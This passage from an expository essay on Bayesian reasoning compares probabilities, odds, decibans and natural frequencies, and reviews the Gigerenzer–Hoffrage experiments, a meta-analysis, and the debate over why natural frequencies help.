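With natural frequencies, most of the shortcuts are unnecessary. The rare-event shortcut avoids multiplying .99 by .096, but a solver who has counts already knows that 95 women are in this group. The big-hit-rate shortcut is unnecessary for the same reason. Only the comparison shortcut still saves a step, because the solver can divide 8 by 95 instead of adding the two and dividing by 103. In the 1995 experiment with counts in the standard menu, participants used this shortcut 20 times, most often (9 times among 30 people) in a problem about suicide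 among professors. The two groups in that problem contained 36 and 120,000 people, so the shortcut made practically no difference to the answer. Of the 20 answers, 17 were correct to the nearest percentage point, and the other three were within four points.

### Odds

The comparison shortcut calculates the exact odds of a hypothesis, which are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Dividing 8 by 95 gives .084, the odds that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. When the odds are small, the shortcut closely approximates the probability.

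Bayes' theorem has its own form for odds, which neither the 1995 problems nor their instructions used:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the test, here 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here .80/.096 = 8.33. It measures how strongly a positive result points towards cancer. The product is 8.33 to 99, or .0842. To change odds back into a probability, as Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, explain, we divide them by themselves plus one:

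.0842 / 1.0842 = .0776

The odds form saves no work for someone who starts with the three rates and wants a probability. It takes six operations, compared with five in the usual formula. A subtraction and a division give the prior odds, a division gives the likelihood ratio, a multiplication gives the posterior odds, and an addition and a division convert those odds to a probability. The odds form is useful when the solver already knows the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, because a single multiplication then gives the posterior odds. It also separates what we thought before the test from what the test adds, which the usual formula mixes together.

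### Log odds

Many people still find multiplication difficult. Juslin and colleagues argue that when people judge without calculating, they take in pieces of information one at a time and adjust their estimate up or down after each. This works for rules that add, because adding .1 is the same adjustment whether the estimate so far is .5 or .9. It does not work for rules that multiply, because the right adjustment depends on the estimate so far. Multiplying by .1 means subtracting .45 from .5, but .81 from .9.

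Logarithms remove this problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Multiplying a number by .1 always subtracts 1 from its base-ten logarithm. The odds form of Bayes' theorem then becomes an addition.

Alan Turing used this method for codebreaking during the Second World War. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which appeared online in 2015, he defines a unit of evidence called the deciban. One deciban of evidence multiplies the odds by the tenth root of ten, or about 1.26, so 10 decibans multiply the odds by 10 and 20 decibans multiply them by 100. We convert odds or a likelihood ratio into decibans by taking the base-ten logarithm and multiplying by 10.

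For the mammography problem, prior odds of 1 to 99 are −19.96 decibans, and the likelihood ratio of 8.33 is 9.21 decibans. The posterior log odds are

−19.96 + 9.21 = −10.75 decibans

or, in round numbers, −20 plus 9. Changing this back gives odds of .0842 and a probability of 7.8%. That last step needs a calculator or a table. But a person who uses decibans often could learn a few fixed points. Zero decibans is 50%, 10 is 91%, 20 is 99%, and −10 is 9%. The answer is therefore a little below 9%.

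In Turing's own example, a man has died and we want to know whether the cause was heart failure. The evidence is that he died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. In Turing's invented statistics, these facts are worth 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, for a total of 18.1. The odds of heart failure before this evidence were 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. Adding this to 18.1 gives about 12 decibans in favour of heart failure, which is odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

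### A second positive test

Suppose the woman has a second test with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, and it is also positive. Suppose too that the tests are independent given her disease status, meaning that the first result does not help to predict the second either among women with cancer or among women without it.

**Probabilities.** With two positive tests, the formula uses the hit rate and the false-positive rate twice each. The two products are .01 × .80 × .80 = .0064 and .99 × .096 × .096 = .00912. The answer is .0064 / (.0064 + .00912) = 41%. A solver can also apply Bayes' theorem twice, using the 7.8% from the first test as the base rate for the second.

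**Natural frequencies.** A sample of 1,000 women is now too small to give whole numbers, because 80% of the 8 women with cancer who test positive on the first test is 6.4. In a sample of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, of whom 80 test positive on the first test and 64 on both. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 test positive on the first test and about 91 on both. The probability that a woman who tests positive twice has cancer is 64 / (64 + 91), or 41%.

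**Odds.** The odds after the first test were .0842. Multiplying by 8.33 again gives .70, which is a probability of 41%.

**Decibans.** Adding 9.21 to −10.75 gives −1.54, which is a little below even.

The comparison shortcut was wrong by less than one percentage point after the first test. After the second, it gives 70% instead of 41% because the groups of true and false positives are now similar in size.

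Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students a similar problem, in which the second test is an ultrasound with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 4%. In counts, 76 of the 80 women with cancer and a positive mammogram also have a positive ultrasound, as do 38 of the 950 women without cancer who had a positive mammogram. The probability of cancer after two positive tests is therefore 76/114, or two thirds. In decibans, the positive ultrasound adds 13.8 to the −10.7 after the mammogram, which gives about 3, or odds of 2 to 1.

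The two versions of this problem are not quite equivalent. The probability version gives the ultrasound's rates for all women with cancer and all women without it. To combine these with the mammogram's rates, a solver must assume that the tests are independent, and the problem does not include that assumption. The frequency version does not need it, because it gives the number of women with a positive mammogram who also had a positive ultrasound.

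Suppose the second test is another mammogram, and the harmless features that caused each false alarm cause another one. If the true positives also repeat, all 8 women with cancer and all 95 without it test positive again. The second test adds no information, so the probability of cancer is still 7.8%. Counting actual patients would show this, but multiplying the odds by 8.33 again would wrongly give 41%.

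This advantage of counts becomes harder to maintain as the number of tests grows. The table below compares the formats for a solver preparing for any combination of positive and negative results from ten tests.

| Processing format | Work for the first test | Extra work for each further test | Numbers to store for ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, with Bayes' formula | Five operations | Two multiplications | 21 |
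| Odds and likelihood ratios | One multiplication, then conversion | One multiplication | 21 |
| Log odds | One addition, then conversion | One addition | 21 |
| Natural frequencies | One addition and one division | None | 2,048 |

Unlike the first three rows, the last row does not assume independence. It contains a separate count for each combination of results, once for ill people and once for healthy ones. With twenty tests, as Hoffrage and colleagues note, there would be more than two million counts. In 1998, Dominic Massaro used this kind of growth to argue that, even with two pieces of evidence, "a frequency algorithm will not work". On paper it does work for two or three tests, and the medical students solved such problems far more often in counts than in probabilities. But with more tests the counts also become unreliable, because most of the 2,048 groups would contain no patients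 unless the sample were very large.

Hoffrage and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the problem small. The first is to assume independence, which is rough but often a good assumption. They report that Laskey and Martignon compared five classification methods on 11 medical data sets. A method that assumes independence did best when trained on 90% of the cases, with 80% of its classifications correct.

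The second method is to cut most of the branches off the tree. One example is a tree for 89 patients with severe chest pain, based on work by Green and Mehr. Patients whose electrocardiogram shows a certain change are classified as high risk with no further questions, and there were 33 of them. Of the other 56, the 29 whose main symptom was not chest pain are classified as low risk. The remaining 27 are classified as high risk if they have at least one further symptom from a list, and 17 did. The tree put all 15 patients who had a heart attack in the high-risk group, along with 35 who did not. It gives a decision but not the probability that Bayes' theorem would give.

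### What each format leaves out

Probabilities leave out the size of the sample. Result 4 is that counts, which include it, make it possible to calculate how uncertain the answer is. Kleiter does this with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of a probability is. Under natural sampling, the curve for the posterior probability depends only on the two counts, 8 and 95. Its mean is 8/103, or 7.8%, and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2.6 percentage points. If the physician had seen ten times as many patients, with counts of 80 and 950, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be 0.8 points.

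This advantage applies only to counts of real cases. The problems in the 1995 experiments use the phrase "10 out of every 1,000 women", which gives a proportion but not the number of women examined. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage acknowledge this and limit their experiments to single estimates.

The short menu leaves out the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so nobody can reuse it for a different population. If 8 of 103 women with positive tests have cancer, the test may have found 8 of 10 cases, 8 of 8, or 8 of 40. We therefore cannot calculate the answer for older women, among whom breast cancer is more common. With the three rates, we only have to replace the base rate. If it is 2%, the answer is 14.5%. In decibans, only the starting point changes, from −20.0 to −16.9.

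In a 1999 comment, the psychologists Lewis and Keren used this point to argue for probabilities. They expected a test's hit rate and false alarm rate to stay fairly stable across groups of women, so a doctor would need only the base rate of each new group. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that these rates often change with the base rate. Younger women have a lower base rate of breast cancer, and mammograms also miss more of their cancers, probably because there is less contrast between cancer and normal tissue. More generally, many tests measure something on a continuous scale, and someone has to decide where a positive result begins. That decision depends on the harm from missed cases and false alarms, which depends in turn on how common the disease is.

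Both sides have a point, because they disagree about how much the rates vary, and that differs from test to test. A doctor with good counts for patients like the one in the room doesn't need rates from elsewhere. Without such counts, rates from elsewhere combined with a new base rate may be the best information available. The standard menu in counts (10 of 1,000, 8 of 10 and 95 of 990) is a reasonable compromise because it allows the short calculation and also shows the rates.

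A similar problem arises when the question is about a group of a different size. If 8 out of 103 women with positive tests have cancer, it takes some arithmetic to work out how many of 1,500 such women have it (about 117). The probability, 7.8%, is the same for any number of women. Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that when the samples in the data and the question differed in size, participants did better if asked for a probability, even when the data were in counts.

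## What did the experiments find?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested their theoretical results in two experiments with students who did not know Bayes' theorem. They made four predictions:

1. More people will reason correctly with natural frequencies than with probabilities.
2. With probabilities, more people will reason correctly in the short menu than in the standard menu.
3. With natural frequencies, the menu will make no difference.
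4. Relative frequencies, such as "1% of women", will be as hard as probabilities.

They tested predictions 1 to 3 in Study 1, and tested prediction 4 in Study 2.

### Fifteen problems in four versions

Sixty students at the University of Salzburg, most of them in psychology, took part in Study 1. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave them 15 problems, including the mammography problem and one about how likely it is that a taxi was blue if an eyewitness says it was. Each problem had four versions, which gave the information as either probabilities or counts, in either the standard or the short menu.

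The students solved every problem twice, in two sessions a week apart. Half received the standard menu in probabilities and the short menu in counts. The other half received the same menus with the formats swapped. The 30 tasks took about two hours in total.

The students wrote their calculations, drawings and notes beside each problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted an answer only if the steps were right and the number matched the exact answer, rounded up or down to a whole percentage point. If the exact answer was 95.3%, for example, they accepted 95% and 96%, but not the 98% that the big-hit-rate shortcut gives. They ignored slips in the final division. Most earlier researchers had looked only at the number, so they could not tell a lucky guess from a correct calculation.

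The table shows how many answers met both conditions.

| Format | Standard menu | Short menu |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% (69 of 433) | 28% (126 of 450) |
| Natural frequencies | 46% (204 of 445) | 50% (221 of 446) |

The results fit the first prediction. In all 15 problems, students did worst with probabilities in the standard menu, the version that most earlier experimenters had used. That version also accounted for 17 of the 21 refusals to answer. The second prediction also held for all 15 problems. The third held approximately, since the short menu improved performance with counts by only four points. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest that this small gain comes from the one addition that the short menu saves.

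They also rejected the simpler explanation that the short menu makes problems easier only because students have two numbers to deal with instead of three. The standard menu has as many pieces of information in counts as in probabilities, but students solved the problems almost three times as often with counts.

Students who received counts also had to answer in counts ("How many of these women do you expect to actually have breast cancer?"), while students who received probabilities had to give the probability for one woman. Because both the information and the question changed, the 30-point gap is harder to attribute to the format of the information alone. Even in the easiest version, half of the answers did not meet the two conditions.

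### What the students did instead

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage used the students' written notes to identify the method behind 84% of the answers. The most common non-Bayesian method, joint occurrence, was to calculate only how often the hypothesis and the evidence occur together. In the mammography problem, this gives .01 × .80 = 0.8%, the share of all screened women who have cancer and test positive. A student who uses this method takes the base rate into account but does not divide by the share of women who test positive.

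Other students gave the hit rate, 80%, as their answer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call this method "Fisherian", after the statistician R. A. Fisher. In Fisher's significance tests, researchers judge a hypothesis only by how probable the data would be if it were true. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage were somewhat reluctant to use the name, because Fisher did not confuse this probability with the probability that the hypothesis is true, although many people who use significance tests do.

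A few students subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 80 − 9.6 = 70.4%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare this to how Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson tested two hypotheses, by comparing the probability of the data under each.

The table shows how often students used each method in the two studies. The figures for joint occurrence and the Fisherian method include variants in which a student adjusted the result by up to five points.

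| Method | Answer to the mammography problem | Study 1 (1,774 answers) | Study 2 (1,080 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 7.8% | 34.9% | 11.7% |
| Joint occurrence | 0.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% |
| Fisherian | 80% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Multiplying all the numbers in the short menu | 0.08% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Likelihood subtraction | 70.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Subtracting the false alarm rate from 100% | 90.4% | – | 3.4% |
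| Base rate only | 1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Other methods | – | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| Not identified | – | 16.5% | 33.0% |

In Study 1, when students had the standard menu in probabilities, they gave 99 Fisherian answers and 69 Bayesian ones. When they had the same menu in counts, they gave 55 Fisherian answers and 204 Bayesian ones. Students could still have answered "8 out of 10" when they had counts, but fewer did.

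These methods also show why it is hard to tell from an estimate alone how someone reasoned. The physicians in Eddy's report who estimated 70% to 80% could have reached that figure by giving the hit rate, lowering it a little, or subtracting the false alarm rate from it. In Study 1, students ignored the false alarm rate about as often (31% of cases) as the base rate (32%), although psychologists usually describe all such errors as neglect of the base rate.

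Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that students had some sense of when a method's answer would be least wrong. Joint occurrence gives the right answer if everyone tests positive, so students with this sense would use it more when positive results are common. The correlation between how common the evidence was and how often students used joint occurrence was .36 in Study 1 and .47 in Study 2. The Fisherian method gives the right answer if the hypothesis is as common as the evidence, and students used it more in problems that came close to this. These findings are suggestive but weak, because the correlations are across 15 problems in Study 1 and 24 in Study 2. With 15 problems, a correlation of .36 could easily arise by chance.

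### Seventy-two problems per student

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage ran Study 2 before Study 1, with only 15 students at the University of Konstanz. They wanted to know whether relative frequencies help and how much a student's method depends on the menu. Each student solved 24 problems in each of the standard, short and hybrid menus, for a total of 72 tasks over three weeks. Half of the problems used probabilities and half used relative frequencies.

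Relative frequencies did not help students find the Bayesian answer, which they found in 60 of 540 tasks with relative frequencies and 66 of 540 with probabilities. The menu mattered more, since 6.4% of answers were Bayesian with the standard menu, 11.1% with the hybrid menu and 17.5% with the short menu. This is the order expected from the number of operations each menu requires.

The students usually changed methods when the menu changed. Each of the 15 students answered each of the 24 problems in all three menus, which gives 360 sets of three answers. The student used the same method all three times in only 16 sets (4%), a Bayesian method in 10 of them and joint occurrence in 6. On average, a student's highest answer to a problem was 40.5 percentage points above the lowest. For the German measles problem, one student's answers ranged from 0.1% to 95.7%.

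The figure of 96% probably overstates how inconsistent the students were. A student who gave the hit rate whenever possible would have to switch methods in the short menu, which does not contain it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage could not identify the method behind a third of the answers, and a student with one unidentified answer could not count as consistent. They also checked whether students followed a more general rule in all three menus. Only 12 of the 360 sets fitted the rule of always picking one number, and only 14 fitted the rule of always combining all of them.

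Participants improved slowly with practice when they got no feedback. The share of Bayesian answers hardly changed over the first 36 tasks. Between the first and second halves of the study, it rose from 4% to 8% in one menu, from 7% to 14% in another, and from 14% to 21% in the third.

### A Harvard problem, physicians and managers

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby published a similar experiment in 1996. They used a problem that researchers had given to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. In the problem, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test is falsely positive for 5% of healthy people. The task is to find the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease, which is about 2%.

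Cosmides and Tooby wrote about a dozen versions of the problem and found that the share of correct answers rose as they turned the probabilities into frequencies piece by piece. In one frequency version, 76% of participants answered correctly, and in the version the researchers thought closest to real life, 92% did. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage report that the benefit fell by about half when the information was in frequencies but the question asked for a single person's probability, or the other way round. Part of the gap in Study 1 therefore probably came from the form of the question.

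Cosmides and Tooby used normalised frequencies, although people often cite this experiment as evidence for natural ones. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs point this out in a 2017 meta-analysis, which Jacobs (2021) reprints in the thesis *On the Significance of Information*. With such a rare disease, normalising the counts makes almost no difference. In the problem, 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, and a natural sample of 1,000 people contains 999 healthy ones, so the answer is 1 out of about 51 in both cases. McDowell and Jacobs also repeat Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez's objection that someone who wrongly divides 1 by 50, leaving the one sick person out of the total, also gets 2%, so some of the correct answers may have come from incorrect reasoning.

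Professionals gave similar results to students. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer tested 48 physicians on diagnostic problems, and they reasoned correctly in 10% of cases with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. The students in Salzburg had reached 16% and 46% in the standard menu. In the experiment that produced the supplier problem, managers were correct 19.7% of the time with probabilities and 38.8% with natural frequencies.

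### Thirty-five papers together

McDowell and Jacobs did a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They collected every study they could find, up to the end of 2015, that directly compared natural frequencies with probabilities or another normalised format. They found 35 papers with 9,611 participants, and took from them 226 estimates of how many people answered correctly, 111 for natural frequencies and 115 for the other formats.

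Across the studies, between 2% and 90% of participants were correct with natural frequencies, and between 1% and 81% with probabilities. Because the results varied so much, McDowell and Jacobs used a statistical model to estimate the result of a basic study, and how much each feature of a study's design raised or lowered it. In a basic study, members of the general public solve a single problem in the standard menu, as plain text. McDowell and Jacobs estimate that 24% of participants in such a study would be correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The odds of a correct answer are about seven times as high with natural frequencies.

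The table gives the estimated effect of the main features, in percentage points.

| Feature of the study | Natural frequencies | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Basic study | 24% | 4% |
| Drawing or diagram added to the text | +23 | +22 |
| Three hypotheses instead of two | +19 | +9 |
| Each participant solves problems in both formats | +13 | −1 |
| Short menu | +12 | +11 |
| Participants are university students or professionals | +7 | +3 |
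| Each additional problem in the same format | +1 | +0.5 |
| Both the number and the written steps must be correct | −2 | +1 |
| Two or more tests, or a test with several possible results | −4 | −2 |

Many of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero in both formats only for drawings. Drawings helped people given probabilities as much as people given natural frequencies. By these estimates, people do about as well with probabilities and a drawing (26%) as with natural frequencies alone (24%), and they do best with natural frequencies and a drawing (47%).

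The short menu helped with probabilities, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted. McDowell and Jacobs were surprised that it helped about as much with natural frequencies, where the calculation is nearly the same in both menus. They suggest that the short menu helps by leaving out the base rate, so that people cannot mistakenly use it as the total in their answer.

They also compared natural frequencies with "chances", a format that uses the same whole numbers but refers to one person. For example, a woman has 10 chances out of 1,000 of having cancer, and in 8 of these 10 chances she will test positive. On average, 40% of people were correct with natural frequencies and 19% with chances. This comparison uses data from three papers, and the model did not adjust for differences in their design.

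About three quarters of the variation in results comes from differences between studies that the features in the model do not explain. The wording and content of the problems are likely sources. McDowell and Jacobs also checked for publication bias and found a slight imbalance, which they think may have made their estimates too low. The advantage of natural frequencies is therefore well established, but the 24% figure does not reliably predict how many people will solve a particular problem.

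### Why the 1995 rates were higher

The students in Study 1 solved 46% of the problems in the standard menu with natural frequencies, almost twice the 24% in the basic study. The design explains most of the difference, because the students were at university, worked with both formats, and had 14 other problems in the same format to practise on. Scoring was strict, but this hardly mattered in the other studies.

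McDowell and Jacobs suggest estimating the result for a particular design by adding up the effects of these features. This gives 24 − 2 + 7 + 13 + 14 = 56% for natural frequencies and 4 + 1 + 3 − 1 + 7 = 14% for probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found 46% and 16%. The estimates are too rough for these differences to mean much, but they suggest that the 1995 rates were not unusually high for a study of this kind.

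Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, gave natural frequencies to 256 laypeople and found that working through several problems helped about as much as brief training. This practice effect also matters outside the laboratory, because a patient with a test result usually has one problem to solve and no chance to practice first.

Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) write in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* that the success rate is usually between 20% and 50% when problems are stated in frequencies. They also emphasise that a small but consistent minority solve problems stated in probabilities without help.

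### Who benefits?

Even natural frequencies require some skill with numbers, which psychologists call numeracy and usually measure with a short test. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave Bayesian problems to 342 college students. Natural frequencies helped overall, but they mainly helped students who scored high in numeracy. Chapman and Liu concluded that people need a certain level of numeracy before the format can help them.

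McDowell and Jacobs made the following estimates from the studies that reported results separately for people with high and low numeracy.

| Numeracy | Natural frequencies | Probabilities | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26% | 4% | 22 points | 9.4 |
| High | 51% | 15% | 36 points | 5.9 |

Whether natural frequencies help people with high or low numeracy more depends on how we measure the benefit. They add 36 correct answers per hundred among people with high numeracy and 22 among people with low numeracy. But the odds of a correct answer rise by a larger factor among people with low numeracy, because so few of them answer correctly when given probabilities. McDowell and Jacobs compare odds and conclude that the evidence does not show a stronger effect for highly numerate people.

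For someone explaining test results to patients, the number of additional correct answers is probably the more useful measure. By that measure the high-numeracy group gains more, as Chapman and Liu argued, although the low-numeracy group also gains a good deal. The estimates come from only 52 of the 226 results, and the model did not adjust for other features of the studies. Most of the researchers also split their participants at the median score of their own sample, so a person with "low" numeracy in a study of university students might count as highly numerate elsewhere.

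Researchers have also found that natural frequencies help children, adolescents and older adults. The model's estimate for students and professionals is only 7 points higher than for the general public when problems use natural frequencies, and 3 points higher when they use probabilities. Either difference could be due to chance.

### Several tests, several diseases

Most of these experiments used one test with two possible results and one disease that a person either has or does not have. Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students four problems that were more complicated. One had a test with three possible results, one had three hypotheses instead of two, one had two tests, and one had three tests. In the results McDowell and Jacobs collected, 35% to 56% of the students solved each problem with natural frequencies, and at most 9% did with probabilities. The average gap was 37 percentage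 points, a little larger than the 30 points in the standard menu of Study 1.

In the meta-analysis, problems with three hypotheses were unexpectedly easier than problems with two. McDowell and Jacobs trace this to the researchers' choice of problems. In one, a machine inspects gemstones that are clear, cracked or blurred. It accepts every clear stone, rejects every cracked one and accepts some of the blurred ones, and the solver must find what share of the accepted stones are clear. The solver can ignore the cracked stones, and the numbers are simple fractions. For example, if a third of the stones are of each kind and half of the blurred ones pass, then 1/3 of all stones are clear and accepted and 1/6 are blurred and accepted, so two thirds of the accepted stones are clear. The result is weak evidence about problems in which a doctor has to consider three diseases, each of which might cause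 the symptom.

Hoffrage and colleagues gave their medical students the counts for every combination of test results. A doctor who has only the rates of a single test has to calculate those counts. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, tested how well people do this. They gave 167 medical students and 162 psychology students the numbers from the mammography problem, presented as a test for a virus. The students had to say how many people with one positive result are infected, and then how many with two positive results are.

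Each student did this in natural frequencies and in odds, in random order. In the odds version, the chance of infection starts at 10 to 990, and each positive result multiplies it by eight, so it is 80 to 990 after one positive test and 640 to 990 after two. In the natural frequency version, the students had to work out that about 6 of the 8 infected people who tested positive would test positive again, as would about 9 of the 95 healthy people who tested positive. About 6 of the 15 people who test positive twice are therefore infected.

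| Question | Natural frequencies | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% correct | 21.6% correct |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% correct | 10.6% correct |

For one test, natural frequencies worked better than odds, and students found them easier to understand. This advantage came mainly from the medical students, since the difference among psychology students was small enough to be due to chance. For two tests, natural frequencies worked worse than odds. Because the comparison was with odds rather than the probability format, it does not repeat the 1995 experiment, but it does show how much the benefit of natural frequencies depends on someone having already sorted the cases. Of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with natural frequencies, only 12 also solved the two-test problem. The most common mistake was to repeat the one-test answer, as if the second test added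 no information.

### Other questions about the same numbers

In nearly all of this research, participants work out a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss, in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, point out that a situation with two yes-or-no events, such as disease and test result, has 16 basic probabilities. Four concern one event alone, such as having the disease. Eight are conditional, like those in Bayes' theorem, and four are joint, such as the chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. Their 2024 study extends the comparison of formats to joint probabilities.

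If natural frequencies help because they simplify the calculation, they should help less when the question asks for the chance that a woman has cancer and tests positive. Probabilities require only one multiplication, while with natural frequencies a solver can read off the 8 women but must still divide by the right total, 1,000. Someone used to the standard question might instead answer 8 out of 10 or 8 out of 103.

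## Why do natural frequencies help?

Counts from one sample differ from percentages in several ways, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1990s about which difference matters most. One explanation is that counts leave the solver fewer and easier operations. Another, the nested sets account, is that counts show which group is part of which. For example, the 8 women with cancer and a positive test are among the 10 with cancer, who are among the 1,000 tested. A third explanation is that people reason best with counts because the human mind adapted to information that arrived one case at a time.

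Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave the first and third explanations together in 1995, and supporters of the ecological rationality account usually rely on both. This causes confusion, because a shorter calculation provides no evidence about evolution. More than one of the explanations could be true. All three predict better results with natural frequencies than with probabilities, so that result cannot distinguish them, but other versions of the problem might. The table shows what we should expect if each explanation were the only true one.

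| Version of the problem | Fewer and easier operations | Visible part-whole structure | Mind adapted to counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same whole numbers, described as one person's chances | As easy as counts | As easy as counts | Harder than counts |
| Counts that leave more arithmetic to do | Harder | No harder if the groups are clear | No harder |
| Percentages that leave only one step | As easy as counts | Depends on how clear the groups are | Harder than counts |
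| The same counts in clearer sentences | No change | Easier | No change |
| Percentages with a diagram of the groups | Little change | Easier | Easier only if the diagram shows things to count |

### A mind adapted to counts

Cosmides and Tooby (1996) make the strongest evolutionary claim in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?* They propose that some of the mind's mechanisms follow rules of probability, but take frequencies as input and produce frequencies as output. These mechanisms would fit the frequentist view of probability, which defines it as how often something happens in a group, so that a single event has no probability. Bayesians instead define probability as a degree of confidence, which a person can have about a single event.

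The evolutionary view starts by asking, as Marr would, what a mechanism for statistical reasoning would have to do in the conditions in which humans evolved. People can observe how often something happens, but not the probability of a single event, which either happens or does not. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (Brase and Hill, 2015), a review that defends this view, gives the example of a woman gathering berries in the Kalahari Desert. She finds food on 90% of her trips to the east canyon in spring and on hardly any in summer, and she can learn this by remembering her trips.

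Cosmides and Tooby also describe a problem with probabilities for single cases, which they take from the statistician Richard von Mises. Mrs. X is 49, and her mother had breast cancer. Suppose that 4 in 100 women aged 35 to 50 get the disease in a year, as do 11 in 100 women aged 45 to 90 and 22 in 100 women aged 45 to 90 whose mothers had it. Mrs. X belongs to all three groups, so her probability could be 4%, 11% or 22%. Giving the risk as a count avoids this ambiguity because the writer has to say which group was counted. But this advantage doesn't depend on whether people evolved to reason with counts.

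Gigerenzer and Hoffrage support the evolutionary premise with research on how animals search for food. Bumblebees, ducks, rats and ants respond closely to changes in how often things happen around them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage add that people, too, are sensitive to frequencies, such as how often they have come across a particular word or letter.

This is good evidence that many species keep track of frequencies, but only indirect evidence about how people solve a printed problem. A bee meets flowers one at a time, while a participant reads someone else's summary. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, point out that people often judge well when they learn about a disease from a series of cases, but badly when they read about it in a word problem. The phrase "95 out of every 990 women" is a description too, and such written descriptions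 are also recent in evolutionary terms.

Brase and Hill accept that written problems have only a loose connection with evolved abilities, and they use this to explain why natural frequencies sometimes fail to help. They argue that people have an evolved ability to use language, and that the difficulty of a physics textbook is not evidence against it. That is reasonable, but by the same argument, success on a written problem is only weak evidence for an evolved mechanism.

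### Does the argument need evolution?

Gigerenzer's main argument doesn't need the evolutionary premise, as the procedures that children learn for Arabic numerals showed. Evolution might still explain why people who have never heard of Bayes' theorem can find the short calculation, but ordinary counting explains this too. Children learn to count and add long before they learn to multiply percentages, and many adults never become confident with percentages. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which Gigerenzer and others gave schoolchildren natural frequencies with rows of icons. Most fourth graders found the exact Bayesian answer, and so did most children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic. This result is consistent with an evolved ability, but also with the task needing little more than counting.

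Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that people would do equally well with "1% of women have breast cancer" and "the probability that a woman has breast cancer is 1%", because both require the same calculation, and they found no difference. If the mind had trouble with single events in particular, people should do better with the first format, which is about frequencies. Eric Johnson and Elisabet Tubau, in their review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, note that this separates the 1995 paper from Cosmides and Tooby's. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage never claimed that the mind is unable to deal with probabilities of single events.

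### Nested sets and chances

Critics first attacked the idea that whole numbers themselves help. Ayal and Beyth-Marom describe a 1999 experiment in which Lewis and Keren gave people two versions of a problem, both in counts. One used Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's natural frequencies, and 30% of participants solved it. The other gave each group in the problem its own total, as normalised frequencies do, and only 4% solved it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted this result, because their calculation is short only when the counts come from one sample.

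In 2000, Jonathan Evans and colleagues argued that no earlier experiment had compared frequencies with probabilities while keeping everything else the same. In their own experiments, frequencies helped only when the text led readers to imagine one group inside another (a "mental model of set inclusion").

Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez reasoned in 2001 that, if this structure is what helps, it should also help in a problem about one person. They wrote problems that describe a single person's chances in whole numbers, a format the meta-analysis later compared with natural frequencies. In one, Mary is tested, and participants fill in how many of her 10 chances are chances of showing the symptom and how many of those go with the disease. People did well, and Girotto and Gonzalez concluded that frequencies are not essential.

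Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman combined these findings into a general theory in 2007. *Different Visualizations Cause Different Strategies When Dealing With Bayesian Situations* summarizes their assumption that the mind has two systems. One is primitive, works by association and makes many errors. The other follows rules and takes account of which group contains which. For example, someone who relies on association may link a positive test with cancer and estimate a high probability of the disease. If the problem makes the groups clear, the same person can switch to the rules and compare 8 women with 103. On this theory, natural frequencies are one of many ways to make the groups clear.

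Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied in the same year. They said the idea of nested sets merely restated two of their own equations, which the critics had overlooked. They welcomed chances as something new, but pointed out that chances use the same numbers as natural frequencies, so their analysis of the calculation already implied that chances would help. They also objected to the two systems, arguing that wrong answers come from several definite rules, such as giving the hit rate, and that a theory with two loosely defined systems can explain almost any result after the fact.

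### How much of the dispute is about words?

Much of the disagreement between researchers who credit natural frequencies and those who credit nested sets is about terminology. The formula for counts divides 8 by 8 + 95, which is a group divided by a larger group that contains it, so anyone who understands the formula already understands the nested sets. Brase and Hill list four names that researchers gave to this structure after 1995 ("subset principle", "set inclusion", "partitive formulation" and "nested-set relations") and argue that all four are other names for natural sampling. Both sides also agree that counts without this structure help little, if at all.

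But the formula is the same whether a problem's text is clear or muddled, so we can't use it to predict whether readers will see the groups. We need experiments to find out, and the nested sets researchers were right to raise the question.

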